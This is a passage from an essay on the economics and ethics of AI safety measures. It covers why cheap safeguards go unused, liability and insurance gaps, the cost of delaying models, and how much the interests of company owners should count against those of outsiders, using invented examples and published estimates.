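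Both measures could have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Some hacking tests need an internet connection, for example to download software, so somebody has to keep a list of permitted connections and update it for every test. When an outside firm builds the environment, each side can assume that the other has closed it off. Reviewing old records is unpleasant for a company because once it knows about a break-in, it has to tell the victim and perhaps the authorities. Google disclosed its May break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. If Google knew earlier, it was probably avoiding legal or reputational damage, and a cheaper way to read logs would not have helped.

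### What surgeons' checklists achieved

It is hard to know how much harm any of these AI measures would have prevented. The effects of safety measures are easier to measure in surgery, because hospitals count deaths. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist requires only a sheet of paper and a few minutes. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the place to operate and the number of sponges used.

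Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and published the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They compared about 3,700 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced it with about 4,000 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

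Hospitals in many countries then adopted the checklist. Ontario, Canada, made its hospitals publish how often they used it, and nearly all reported using it in almost every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 of these hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist. It covered more than 100,000 operations in the three months before and a similar number in a three-month period afterwards. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

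The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario. The confidence interval for the odds of dying ran from a reduction of about 20% to an increase of 3%, which rules out a fall in deaths by almost half, as in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, which left less to improve. The 2009 study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of the benefit it found may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

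Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, gave another explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. He argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported their own compliance, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands, without the team stopping to talk. Even in the 2009 study, where researchers were present and tracked six basic safety steps, teams carried out all six in only 57% of operations after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before.

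If Leape is right, the checklist was officially in use in Ontario but wasn't actually followed often enough. The form was cheap, but using it properly meant getting a senior surgeon to stop and listen to a junior nurse. A cheaper form would not have helped with that, because the difficulty was the change in who has authority in the room, not the money.

The White House commitments produced a similar pattern. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to a group that shares safety information, because they had joined a consortium run by the American government's AI Safety Institute. Only seven got credit for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on marking images and sound as AI-generated, but half of them made no models that generate either.

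A developer can test whether a safety measure works in practice by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone catches it. For example, it could leave a harmless connection open in a test environment without telling the team, as security departments send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research favours techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying, because a company that acts mainly to satisfy outsiders may put its efforts into "safety theater". This is one reason he likes AI control, Redwood's work on using untrustworthy AI systems safely. He thinks outsiders can check control measures more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned.

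### Finding out why a cheap measure goes unused

The right remedy depends on why a cheap measure went unused. Someone who wants a developer to adopt one can start by looking for these signs.

| Reason | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Two teams, or a developer and its contractor, each thought the other was doing it. | Name one person who must confirm that the measure works before the job starts. |
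| Nobody measures the benefit | Managers know what the measure costs but have no count of the failures it caught or missed. | Record near misses and plant faults. |
| The results create legal exposure | Lawyers delay or shorten reports, or the company discloses a problem only when outsiders ask. | Protect companies that report problems promptly, or require all of them to report. |
| Managers fear a precedent | The company does it once, or in private, and won't promise to repeat it. | Agree on a trial with a fixed scope and end date. |
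| Managers don't believe in the risk | They refuse even when someone else offers to pay and do the work. | Show them the failure in their own systems. |
| The measure is for show | The company has a policy, but staff can't name a decision that it changed. | Judge results instead of paperwork, and let outsiders check them. |

Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, so it looks as if nobody was responsible for the open connection. Disbelief seems to explain Anthropic's late review of the records better, since the company could have searched for such incidents earlier but did so only after OpenAI's disclosure had made them seem likely. Salesforce's reward programme is harder to explain. The company may have feared the payments, or nobody there may have noticed that the rules left out its AI systems. An outsider could find out by asking the company to add the sentence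 that would include them.

Companies can neglect the same measure for different reasons. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. According to the institute's reviewers, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, so a cheaper template for a framework would probably not interest them. The three Chinese companies work under binding national rules on content and security assessments, and the institute suggests that they may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government tells them what it expects. These companies might quickly produce a framework if a regulator asked for one, whatever they believe about the risk.

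Fixing one problem can expose another. A company might appoint someone to check its test environments, then find that she has no authority to stop a test that is about to begin. She would keep checking and her reports would look complete, but her work would have no practical effect.

### When "there must have been a hidden cost" is a good reply

Someone who believes that cheap measures get adopted can reply that an unused measure can't really have been cheap. This is often right, because reward programmes need staff, safety reports can delay launches, and the surgical checklist requires surgeons to give up some authority. An outsider who sees only the price of the paperwork will underestimate these burdens.

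But if the only evidence for the hidden cost is that the company didn't adopt the measure, no unused measure could count against the claim. The claim would then be as empty as saying that companies adopt only what they are willing to pay for. Shlegeris's model has the same weakness. There is no unit for pressure or inconvenience, so one can always say that the pressure was greater if the company adopted a measure, and that the inconvenience was greater if it didn't.

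The reply is testable only if the defender names the cost and predicts what will happen when somebody removes it. Suppose a company says it has no reward programme for its AI systems because it lacks staff to read the reports. A charity could offer to pay for the staff. If the company then starts a programme, it was telling the truth about the cost. If it keeps raising new objections as each one is resolved, staffing was probably not the obstacle.

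Anthropic's review of its records comes close to such a test. The company first read them in late July 2026, and there is no sign that doing so had become cheaper. Either the pressure on Anthropic or its estimate of the risk had changed. A defender of the claim could answer that Anthropic had reasonably expected to gain nothing from a review until OpenAI's disclosure. But that reduces the claim to a weaker one, that developers adopt the measures they believe will be profitable. When a developer is wrong about that, better evidence will help more than a cheaper technique.

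Defenders of the claim that developers adopt commercially viable measures can answer most of these cases better by using the strict definition of viability. A measure that costs a little and brings the developer no return loses money, so it isn't viable, and developers can ignore it without contradicting the claim. Safety reports and whistleblower policies may well be measures of this kind. They still count against the looser belief that making a technique cheap is enough to get it adopted.

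The check on test environments is the hardest case to reconcile with the strict claim. It takes seconds, while the failures led Anthropic to suspend its hacking tests, notify three organisations and explain itself to the press. By almost any estimate of that harm, the check is worthwhile for the developer even if nobody else benefits. The invented developer could test whether cost was the obstacle in its own case by making the manager of its hacking tests responsible for the connection and changing nothing else. If the checks then begin at the same $1 million a year, cost was not what prevented them.

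## What the measure is worth to society

The hypothetical developer's checks on its test computers would pay for themselves through benefits to the company alone. Its $300 million-a-year safeguard would lose the company money, because most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. An accident would do $200 billion of harm in total, and the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of one by one percentage point, so it prevents an expected $2 billion of harm a year. After its cost, society is $1.7 billion a year better off.

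The table shows the break-even cost of one safeguard for each party that might decide whether to adopt it. The first and third figures come from the example of two rival companies.

| Who decides (invented example) | What the decider counts | Break-even cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone, with a rival | Its own accident losses avoided, minus business lost to the rival | $40 million |
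| A developer without rivals | Its own accident losses avoided | $100 million |
| Both developers, bound to the same choice | Accident losses avoided at both companies | $150 million |
| Society | All harm avoided, whoever suffers it | $2 billion |

Society's sum leaves out the $60 million of business that a lone adopter loses, because the rival gains it.

If the safeguard costs $300 million, neither company would want even a binding agreement to install it. Yet if both installed it, society would gain $3.4 billion a year after costs.

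Some safety measures are not worth their cost to anyone. If the safeguard cut the yearly risk only from 2% to 1.9%, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year but cost $300 million, so society should decline it too. At that cost, a safeguard has to cut the risk by at least 0.15 percentage points to be worth adopting. A second safeguard may also be worth less than the first. Once the first has lowered the risk to 1%, another that halves the remaining risk prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year instead of $2 billion.

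### Why owners face so little of the harm

The hypothetical developer bears 5% of the harm from its accident. The owners of a real company may bear a similarly small share, partly because many victims have no dealings with the company. Someone harmed by another person's use of a model can't demand a refund or switch to a rival, as a customer could.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes many possible harms from AI. Chakravorti points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that it treats them as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, has compiled a register of AI risks with the charity Oxfam. The harms he finds missing from the prospectus include those to a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and to a Kenyan worker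 whose job was to label toxic content. These omissions are unsurprising, since the purpose of a prospectus is to warn investors. Chakravorti thinks some of the omitted harms could eventually cost shareholders money, in which case the private return on preventing them is higher than it now appears.

Other victims can't tell which company's system harmed them, or whether an AI system was involved. If the invented developer's $10 billion loss consisted entirely of compensation, and victims could trace only half of its accidents, the safeguard would save it $50 million a year instead of $100 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one that is "judgment proof", meaning that it can't pay what it owes. A court could in principle make up for untraced accidents by awarding higher damages in the cases it does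 hear, but higher damages have no effect on a company that has already lost everything.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how this limit affects behaviour. In his example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no further reason to take care. Similarly, an electric company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

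In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The accident does harm ℓ, and the injurer has assets y. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer that must pay for any accident it causes minimises x + p(x)y if y is less than ℓ. If its assets equal a tenth of the harm, it values each reduction in risk at a tenth of the value to society. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care.

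The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Taking enough care then removes the liability completely, instead of just making an accident less likely. Suppose again that the hypothetical developer's loss is all compensation, and that a court would regard the safeguard as sufficient care. Installing it would eliminate the developer's 2% annual chance of paying $10 billion. The expected saving is $200 million a year, which is still less than the $300 million cost.

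A large frontier developer could pay the damages for some accidents. Anthropic's share sale valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Much of that value reflects expected profits and would shrink after a serious accident. Before the sale, the company had $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company of this size could probably pay a large part of a $200 billion bill, so how much of the cost its owners bore would depend mainly on what the law made it pay and whether victims could trace the harm.

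The limit on assets matters much more in a catastrophe. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025). At that rate, the full $1.5 trillion would compensate for 150,000 deaths, whereas Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States alone. Once a company has lost everything, further deaths cost its owners nothing, so they pay for a smaller share of the harm as the catastrophe gets worse.

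### What insurers cover

Insurance could in theory close this gap. If the hypothetical developer were liable for all $200 billion and bought full cover at a fair price, it would pay $4 billion a year without the safeguard and $2 billion with it. The $2 billion saving would equal the safeguard's full value to society. But if the developer had only $10 billion to lose, $3.8 billion of the $4 billion premium would cover losses it would not bear if uninsured. Shavell shows that parties who could cause harm buy no cover if their assets are low enough, even if they dislike risk.

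A developer that wanted full insurance would also struggle to find it. In 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That would cover 0.15% of the harm in the invented accident. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits, and Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

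Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The company also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. These warnings are consistent with what insurers are doing, but they don't show how much insurance Anthropic has, because companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong.

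By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few of these exclusions had reached customers, and older policies that don't mention AI may still pay for some accidents, such as a robot injuring workers or an AI agent making unauthorised transactions. Some new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

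More insurance would not always lead to more care, because insurers can lower premiums only for precautions they can check. In Shavell's example, insurance weakens a nuclear plant owner's reason to train its operators if the insurer can't tell how good the training is. An AI insurer could more easily confirm that a test computer has no internet connection than that staff take alerts seriously.

### What society loses by waiting

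The $300 million covers only the developer's costs. Customers also lose when a new model arrives late or refuses a harmless request. In the invented example, the safeguard delays each year's model by ten days. If each day of delay costs customers $20 million in benefits beyond the price they would have paid, the safeguard costs society another $200 million a year but is still well worth having. Customers would have to lose $1.7 billion a year, or $170 million for each day of delay, to cancel its value.

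They could lose that much if the delayed model would have saved lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI will one day halve the death rate, reaching that point ten days later means more than 800,000 additional deaths. At $10 million each, the loss is about $8 trillion, or 4,000 times what the safeguard is worth in a year. Even if the cures were delayed by only 1/4,000 of those ten days, the loss would outweigh the safeguard's net benefit. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an earlier cure would have saved, and their families won't sue.

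Economic theory gives this argument some support. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. On one common assumption, people would accept a 33% risk. If they are more cautious, they accept 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halves mortality, even the most cautious people in his calculation accept about 25%, because they value extra years of life highly and someone who cares only about staying alive sees death from AI as no worse than death from cancer.

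Delay may also prolong other dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose research Jones discusses, suggest that the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not rich enough to spend what it should on protection. If so, moving through that period faster could make people safer.

The weight this case deserves depends first on whether delaying a model delays cures. New drugs need trials and factories however capable AI becomes, and another developer may release a similar model in the meantime. An accident could also delay cures if governments responded by halting AI development. The safeguard prevents one accident per century on average and causes ten days' delay a year. It therefore speeds up progress overall if an accident would lead to a halt of more than 1,000 days, a little under three years.

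The argument also counts only against the delay a measure causes, which accounts for $30 million of the safeguard's $300 million cost. If the developer can do the same work while it trains the model, it can avoid the delay and keep the protection. Anyone persuaded that earlier cures save many lives should prefer safety measures that use money and computing to ones that postpone a release.

If halving mortality would save 30 million lives a year, a year's delay would lose that many, while extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who expect a year of safety research to cut the risk by several points should accept the delay, while those who expect it to achieve nothing should oppose it. Jones's 25% doesn't settle whether to delay, because his slides compare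 developing AI with not developing it. Someone who would accept a 25% risk to get the cures would still prefer to wait a year and face 15%. The comparison of lives also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and little from a year's delay.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In his paper on existential risk, Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is 5–6% of output a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

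The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In the model, spending x lowers the risk of extinction to (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx), where δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the share of it that spending can prevent, and α measures how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is preventable, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the preventable part.

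With these numbers, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 5.9% if spending can prevent only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if society also counts as many future people as are alive today. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

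The main result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per person. That spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations in this March 2025 version appear to set ten years of spending against a single year's consumption, which understates its cost tenfold. With that corrected, the model's optimal spending is zero in the main case, and the risk would have to be ten times higher to justify the same spending levels.

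| Best yearly spending over ten years | Risk assumed by Jones | Risk needed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% of output | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% of output | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% of output | 2% | 20% |

The case for large spending may still hold after the correction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the numbers then depend on the respondents' guesses about the danger and on Jones's guess about how well spending works, which nobody has measured. Justifying a smaller programme takes less optimism. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which would be worth it if it cut the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points.

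Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His estimate also covers society's total spending on safety, so it can't show whether any particular technique is worth buying.

### Gan's estimate of who should give up computing

Money is only one measure of what people give up for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures it by the AI services that customers lose. In his model, a developer uses 50% of its computing for research into more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Within 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and over that period humanity has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. A regulator can move more computing into safety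 research, as long as the loss of services to customers stays within a set limit.

In the main case, the allowance is a loss of 11.5% of the value of customers' services over the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of average service. If safety research takes a constant share of computing, that share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using the same allowance early reduces the chance to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all computing and returns to 5% once the AI is halfway to its final level of capability, about 15 months in. Early knowledge protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because the first models are weaker and there is less computing to give up. If the starting risk is 25%, using the allowance early reduces it to 14%.

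The regulator could also take computing from capability research. This slows progress and gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that becomes free when capability research ends. If customers could use all of that computing, they lose a lot by waiting, and the computing for extra safety research should usually come from their share alone. Capability research should contribute too if customers couldn't use the freed computing, because they then lose little by waiting. The table shows the lowest chance of catastrophe that Gan found, starting from 75%.

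| Limit on lost services | Customers fund all extra safety | Research may also give up computing, and customers can use what it later frees | Research may also give up computing, but customers can't use what it later frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The answer can change if the developer already spends most of its computing on research. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes more than 64% of computing. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and safety work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

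Anyone who strongly believes that AI will soon produce cures has a reason to prefer taking the computing from customers, because capability then advances on schedule. Gan doesn't count cures separately, and some of the customers who lost computing might be medical researchers.

The probabilities of 75% and 25% are assumptions, and Gan calls the results a conditional scenario, not an estimate. He took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Changing that figure alters how much risk remains but not who should give up the computing. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 5%, early safety research lowers it to 2.6%. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is worth about $239,000 per person, valuing each life at $10 million. Two months of AI services would be worth only about $15,000 per person, even if they equalled everything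 Americans now produce in that time.

The results depend more on how well safety research works. Gan set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He took that reduction from the AI Futures Project too, but he himself chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. He also assumes the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. When he lets the danger continue after that point, with a constant share for safety research and the same 11.5% limit on lost services, the chance of catastrophe is 99%.

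## How much owners' interests should count

If a law made both developers in the invented example install the $300 million safeguard, the owners of each company would lose $150 million a year and outsiders would gain $3.7 billion. Anyone who thinks a dollar is worth the same whoever has it would favor the law. Others believe that managers owe owners a loyalty they don't owe outsiders, or that outsiders have rights that no profit can outweigh.

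### Friedman's division of labour

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for putting owners first in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that a manager works for the owners and should run the company as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who cuts pollution more than the law requires and more than benefits the company is spending other people's money. Such a manager, he said, is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds without having been elected to do so.

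On this view, the invented developers should leave the safeguard out until the law requires it. Friedman left the rules to government, and a legislature that compared the owners' $300 million a year with the outsiders' $3.7 billion would have good reason to pass such a law. This arrangement works if legislators act quickly, but if they take five years, outsiders lose an expected $18.5 billion while the owners keep $1.5 billion. Legislators may well be slow with AI, because the developers know much more about their models than anyone in government.

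Companies can also delay legislation. Each developer would profit from spending up to $150 million a year to stop the rule. The outsiders' gain, shared equally among 8 billion people, is 46 cents each, so few of them would campaign for the rule. A company that has helped keep the law weak can't defend its conduct by saying that society sets the rules.

Friedman's defenders can answer that ethical custom forbids misleading lawmakers, and that he often attacked businesses for seeking favours from government. Some lobbying also promotes safety, as when OpenAI asked California to require monitoring. Still, a manager who relies on Friedman's argument ought to tell lawmakers what the company knows about the danger.

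Friedman accepted that some owners, such as people who set up a hospital or a school, want something other than profit, and that their managers should then pursue that aim. His argument is therefore consistent with a company losing money on safety if its owners invested on the understanding that it might.

### Owners who care about more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree that managers should serve shareholders but deny that this means maximising the value of the shares. Many people pay extra for an electric car or fair-trade coffee because they care about the effects on others, and they presumably still care when they buy shares. Shareholders also have to live in the world that the company affects.

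Friedman would answer that the company should earn the money and let shareholders donate it. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if a donation can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. For example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings would achieve more by getting a retailer to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating the profits from those sales to gun control.

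In the AI example, donating the $300 million would do more good than installing the safeguard only if the charity can do more than $12 of good with each dollar. Some charities probably can. If a life is valued at $10 million, any charity that saves one for less than about $810,000 would meet that bar, and charities that hand out malaria nets are usually thought to need only a few thousand dollars. An owner who would donate the whole sum therefore has a serious argument against the safeguard, but most owners would keep the money.

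Hart and Zingales want companies to let shareholders vote on such questions. Someone who owns a millionth of each developer would lose $300 a year from the safeguard and get back 46 cents as a member of the public, so a purely selfish owner would vote against it. But the safeguard would also give other people $3.7 billion. An owner who expected to cast the deciding vote would support it if she valued a stranger's dollar even a twelve-millionth as much as her own. An owner with 1% of each company would lose $3 million, so she would need to value a stranger's dollar about 10,000 times as much as the smaller owner would.

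Small shareholders can also make a company more ruthless, through a process Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". A buyer who plans to drop a costly policy can offer a high price for the shares. Each small shareholder knows her decision won't determine the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and sells.

Investors with broad holdings may favour the safeguard for purely financial reasons. Suppose an investor owns the same small fraction of every listed company, including both developers. If at least 8.1% of the outsiders' gain goes to other listed companies, perhaps because their business suffers fewer interruptions, the investor's portfolio makes money. The investor also doesn't mind if one developer adopts alone and loses $60 million of business to the other, because the portfolio includes both. Widespread ownership of this kind could weaken the prisoner's dilemma. But the founders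 and staff who run an AI company usually have most of their wealth in that company.

### Counting everyone alike

Under equal weighting, the owners' losses count as much as anyone else's. Economists often apply this idea through the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The outsiders could give the owners $300 million a year and keep $3.4 billion, so the safeguard passes. If the developers left it out, the owners could not compensate the outsiders and still be better off. The test doesn't require anyone to make the payment, so the owners may go uncompensated.

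An owner's dollar would have to count about 12 times as much as an outsider's to reverse the verdict. This figure depends heavily on how well the safeguard works, as the table shows for a law that binds both developers.

| Cut in each developer's yearly risk (invented example) | Owners' combined loss | Outsiders' gain | Weight on owners' dollars at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $300 million | $3.7 billion | 12.3 |
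| 0.5 points | $450 million | $1.85 billion | 4.1 |
| 0.25 points | $525 million | $925 million | 1.8 |
| 0.15 points | $555 million | $555 million | 1.0 |
| 0.1 points | $570 million | $370 million | 0.65 |

In the last row, the safeguard fails even if everyone's interests count equally. People who agree on how much owners' interests should count can therefore still disagree about a safeguard because they expect it to have different effects.

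Giving owners' interests 12 times the weight of outsiders' would be hard to justify. The usual reason for unequal weights is that a dollar matters more to a poor person. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, a weight of 12 would be justified only if the owners had about a twelfth of the outsiders' income. Shareholders are mostly richer than other people, so this reasoning favours the outsiders. A manager's special duty to the owners, if it resembles a lawyer's duty to a client, might not justify the weight either. A client can't authorise a lawyer to do what the client has no right to do, and it isn't obvious that the owners have a right to endanger strangers.

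Counting every dollar equally can also mean counting some lives for less than others, because economists often value a life by what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and poor people can pay less. If the $185 billion of harm to outsiders consisted entirely of deaths valued at $10 million each, it would represent 18,500 deaths. If the victims lived in countries where a life was valued at $500,000, the outsiders' yearly gain would shrink to $185 million. The safeguard would then fail the compensation test, although it would still prevent an average of 370 deaths a year. Anyone who wants to count people equally should use the same value for every life.

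### People who never agreed to the risk

An owner who gives the profits to a malaria charity may save more lives than the safeguard would, but they are different people's lives. This matters a great deal to people who think in terms of rights. They hold that someone exposed to a danger without consenting to it or benefiting from it has a claim against whoever created it, and that the creator's profit can't cancel that claim.

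Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so a right never to face any risk would rule out ordinary activities such as driving. If all the harm in the AI example were deaths, the two developers without safeguards would cause an average of 740 a year, a risk of about 1 in 11 million for each person alive. The risk from driving is much higher. Drivers in the United States kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year, a risk of around 1 in 50,000 for each resident.

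The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way around this in 2003. In his view, people have a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, for example, but most pedestrians also ride in cars or buy goods that arrive by road. Someone who gets nothing from AI has a stronger complaint against its developers than a pedestrian has against drivers.

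In the example, Hansson's condition would probably require the developers to install the safeguard, and perhaps also to share AI's benefits more widely. It might require the safeguard even in the last row of the table, where equal weighting would reject it, because the people who would pay for it also create the danger. But somebody still has to decide which precautions a fair system includes, and the cost of those precautions will surely affect the decision.

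The comparison with driving fails if the risk is large. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nobody would accept a 10% chance of death from other people's driving. Even if governments consent on their citizens' behalf when they allow AI development, the American government can't consent for people in Kenya or the Netherlands.

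### The owners' best arguments

Owners may lose all the money they put up, but they chose to take that risk, they share in the profits if the company succeeds, and limited liability means they can't lose more than they invested. Outsiders have none of these advantages. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, also warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public mission. If they did, the lower price compensated them in advance.

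A stronger argument is that nobody would pay to develop AI without the prospect of a return, and everyone would then lose its benefits. This is a good reason not to ignore the owners' losses, but how much it matters depends on how large those losses are. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, a yearly loss of $150 million would be about 0.2% of revenue. Its donation-matching programme added $2.0 billion to its costs in that quarter alone, and investors still bought the shares. A much more expensive safety measure could discourage them, especially since Anthropic must also pay for the computing it has committed to buy.

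Owners can also argue that if a careful company fails, careless ones will be left to develop AI. Because this argument is about outsiders' safety, even someone who cares nothing about the owners could accept it as a reason to give the company's survival heavy weight. The argument is weak against a rule that binds both developers. It applies better to a developer that would adopt alone and lose $260 million a year, or to a rule that foreign rivals can escape. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether American companies will loosen their safeguards as they face more competition from open Chinese models. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, so outsiders should accept the argument only if the company can show that the cost threatens its survival and that its rivals are more dangerous.

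Finally, ordinary savers own shares through their pensions, but those with broad portfolios may gain from the safeguard on balance, and a frontier developer's largest owners are often not ordinary savers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for Anthropic's seven co-founders that total 1.7 billion shares, including some options, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83. Buyers in the share sale got 980 million shares in total.

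### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

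The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A court would therefore probably accept a board's decision either to install the invented safeguard or to reject it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the law as giving the company "legal latitude" to weigh effects on others, for example when deciding whether to release a system.

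Directors of ordinary companies have much of this latitude too, since they can usually argue that safety will be profitable in the long run. The difference is clearest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 just because they thought he would police the public square unfairly. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have taken that concern into account.

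Outsiders can't enforce the duty to balance. In a listed company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over it. A charity could afford $2 million of shares, but it would still have to persuade a court that no sensible person would have made the board's decision. People harmed by an AI system can sue for damages under other laws, but they can't use this duty to make the developer install a safeguard.

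### Who decides at Anthropic

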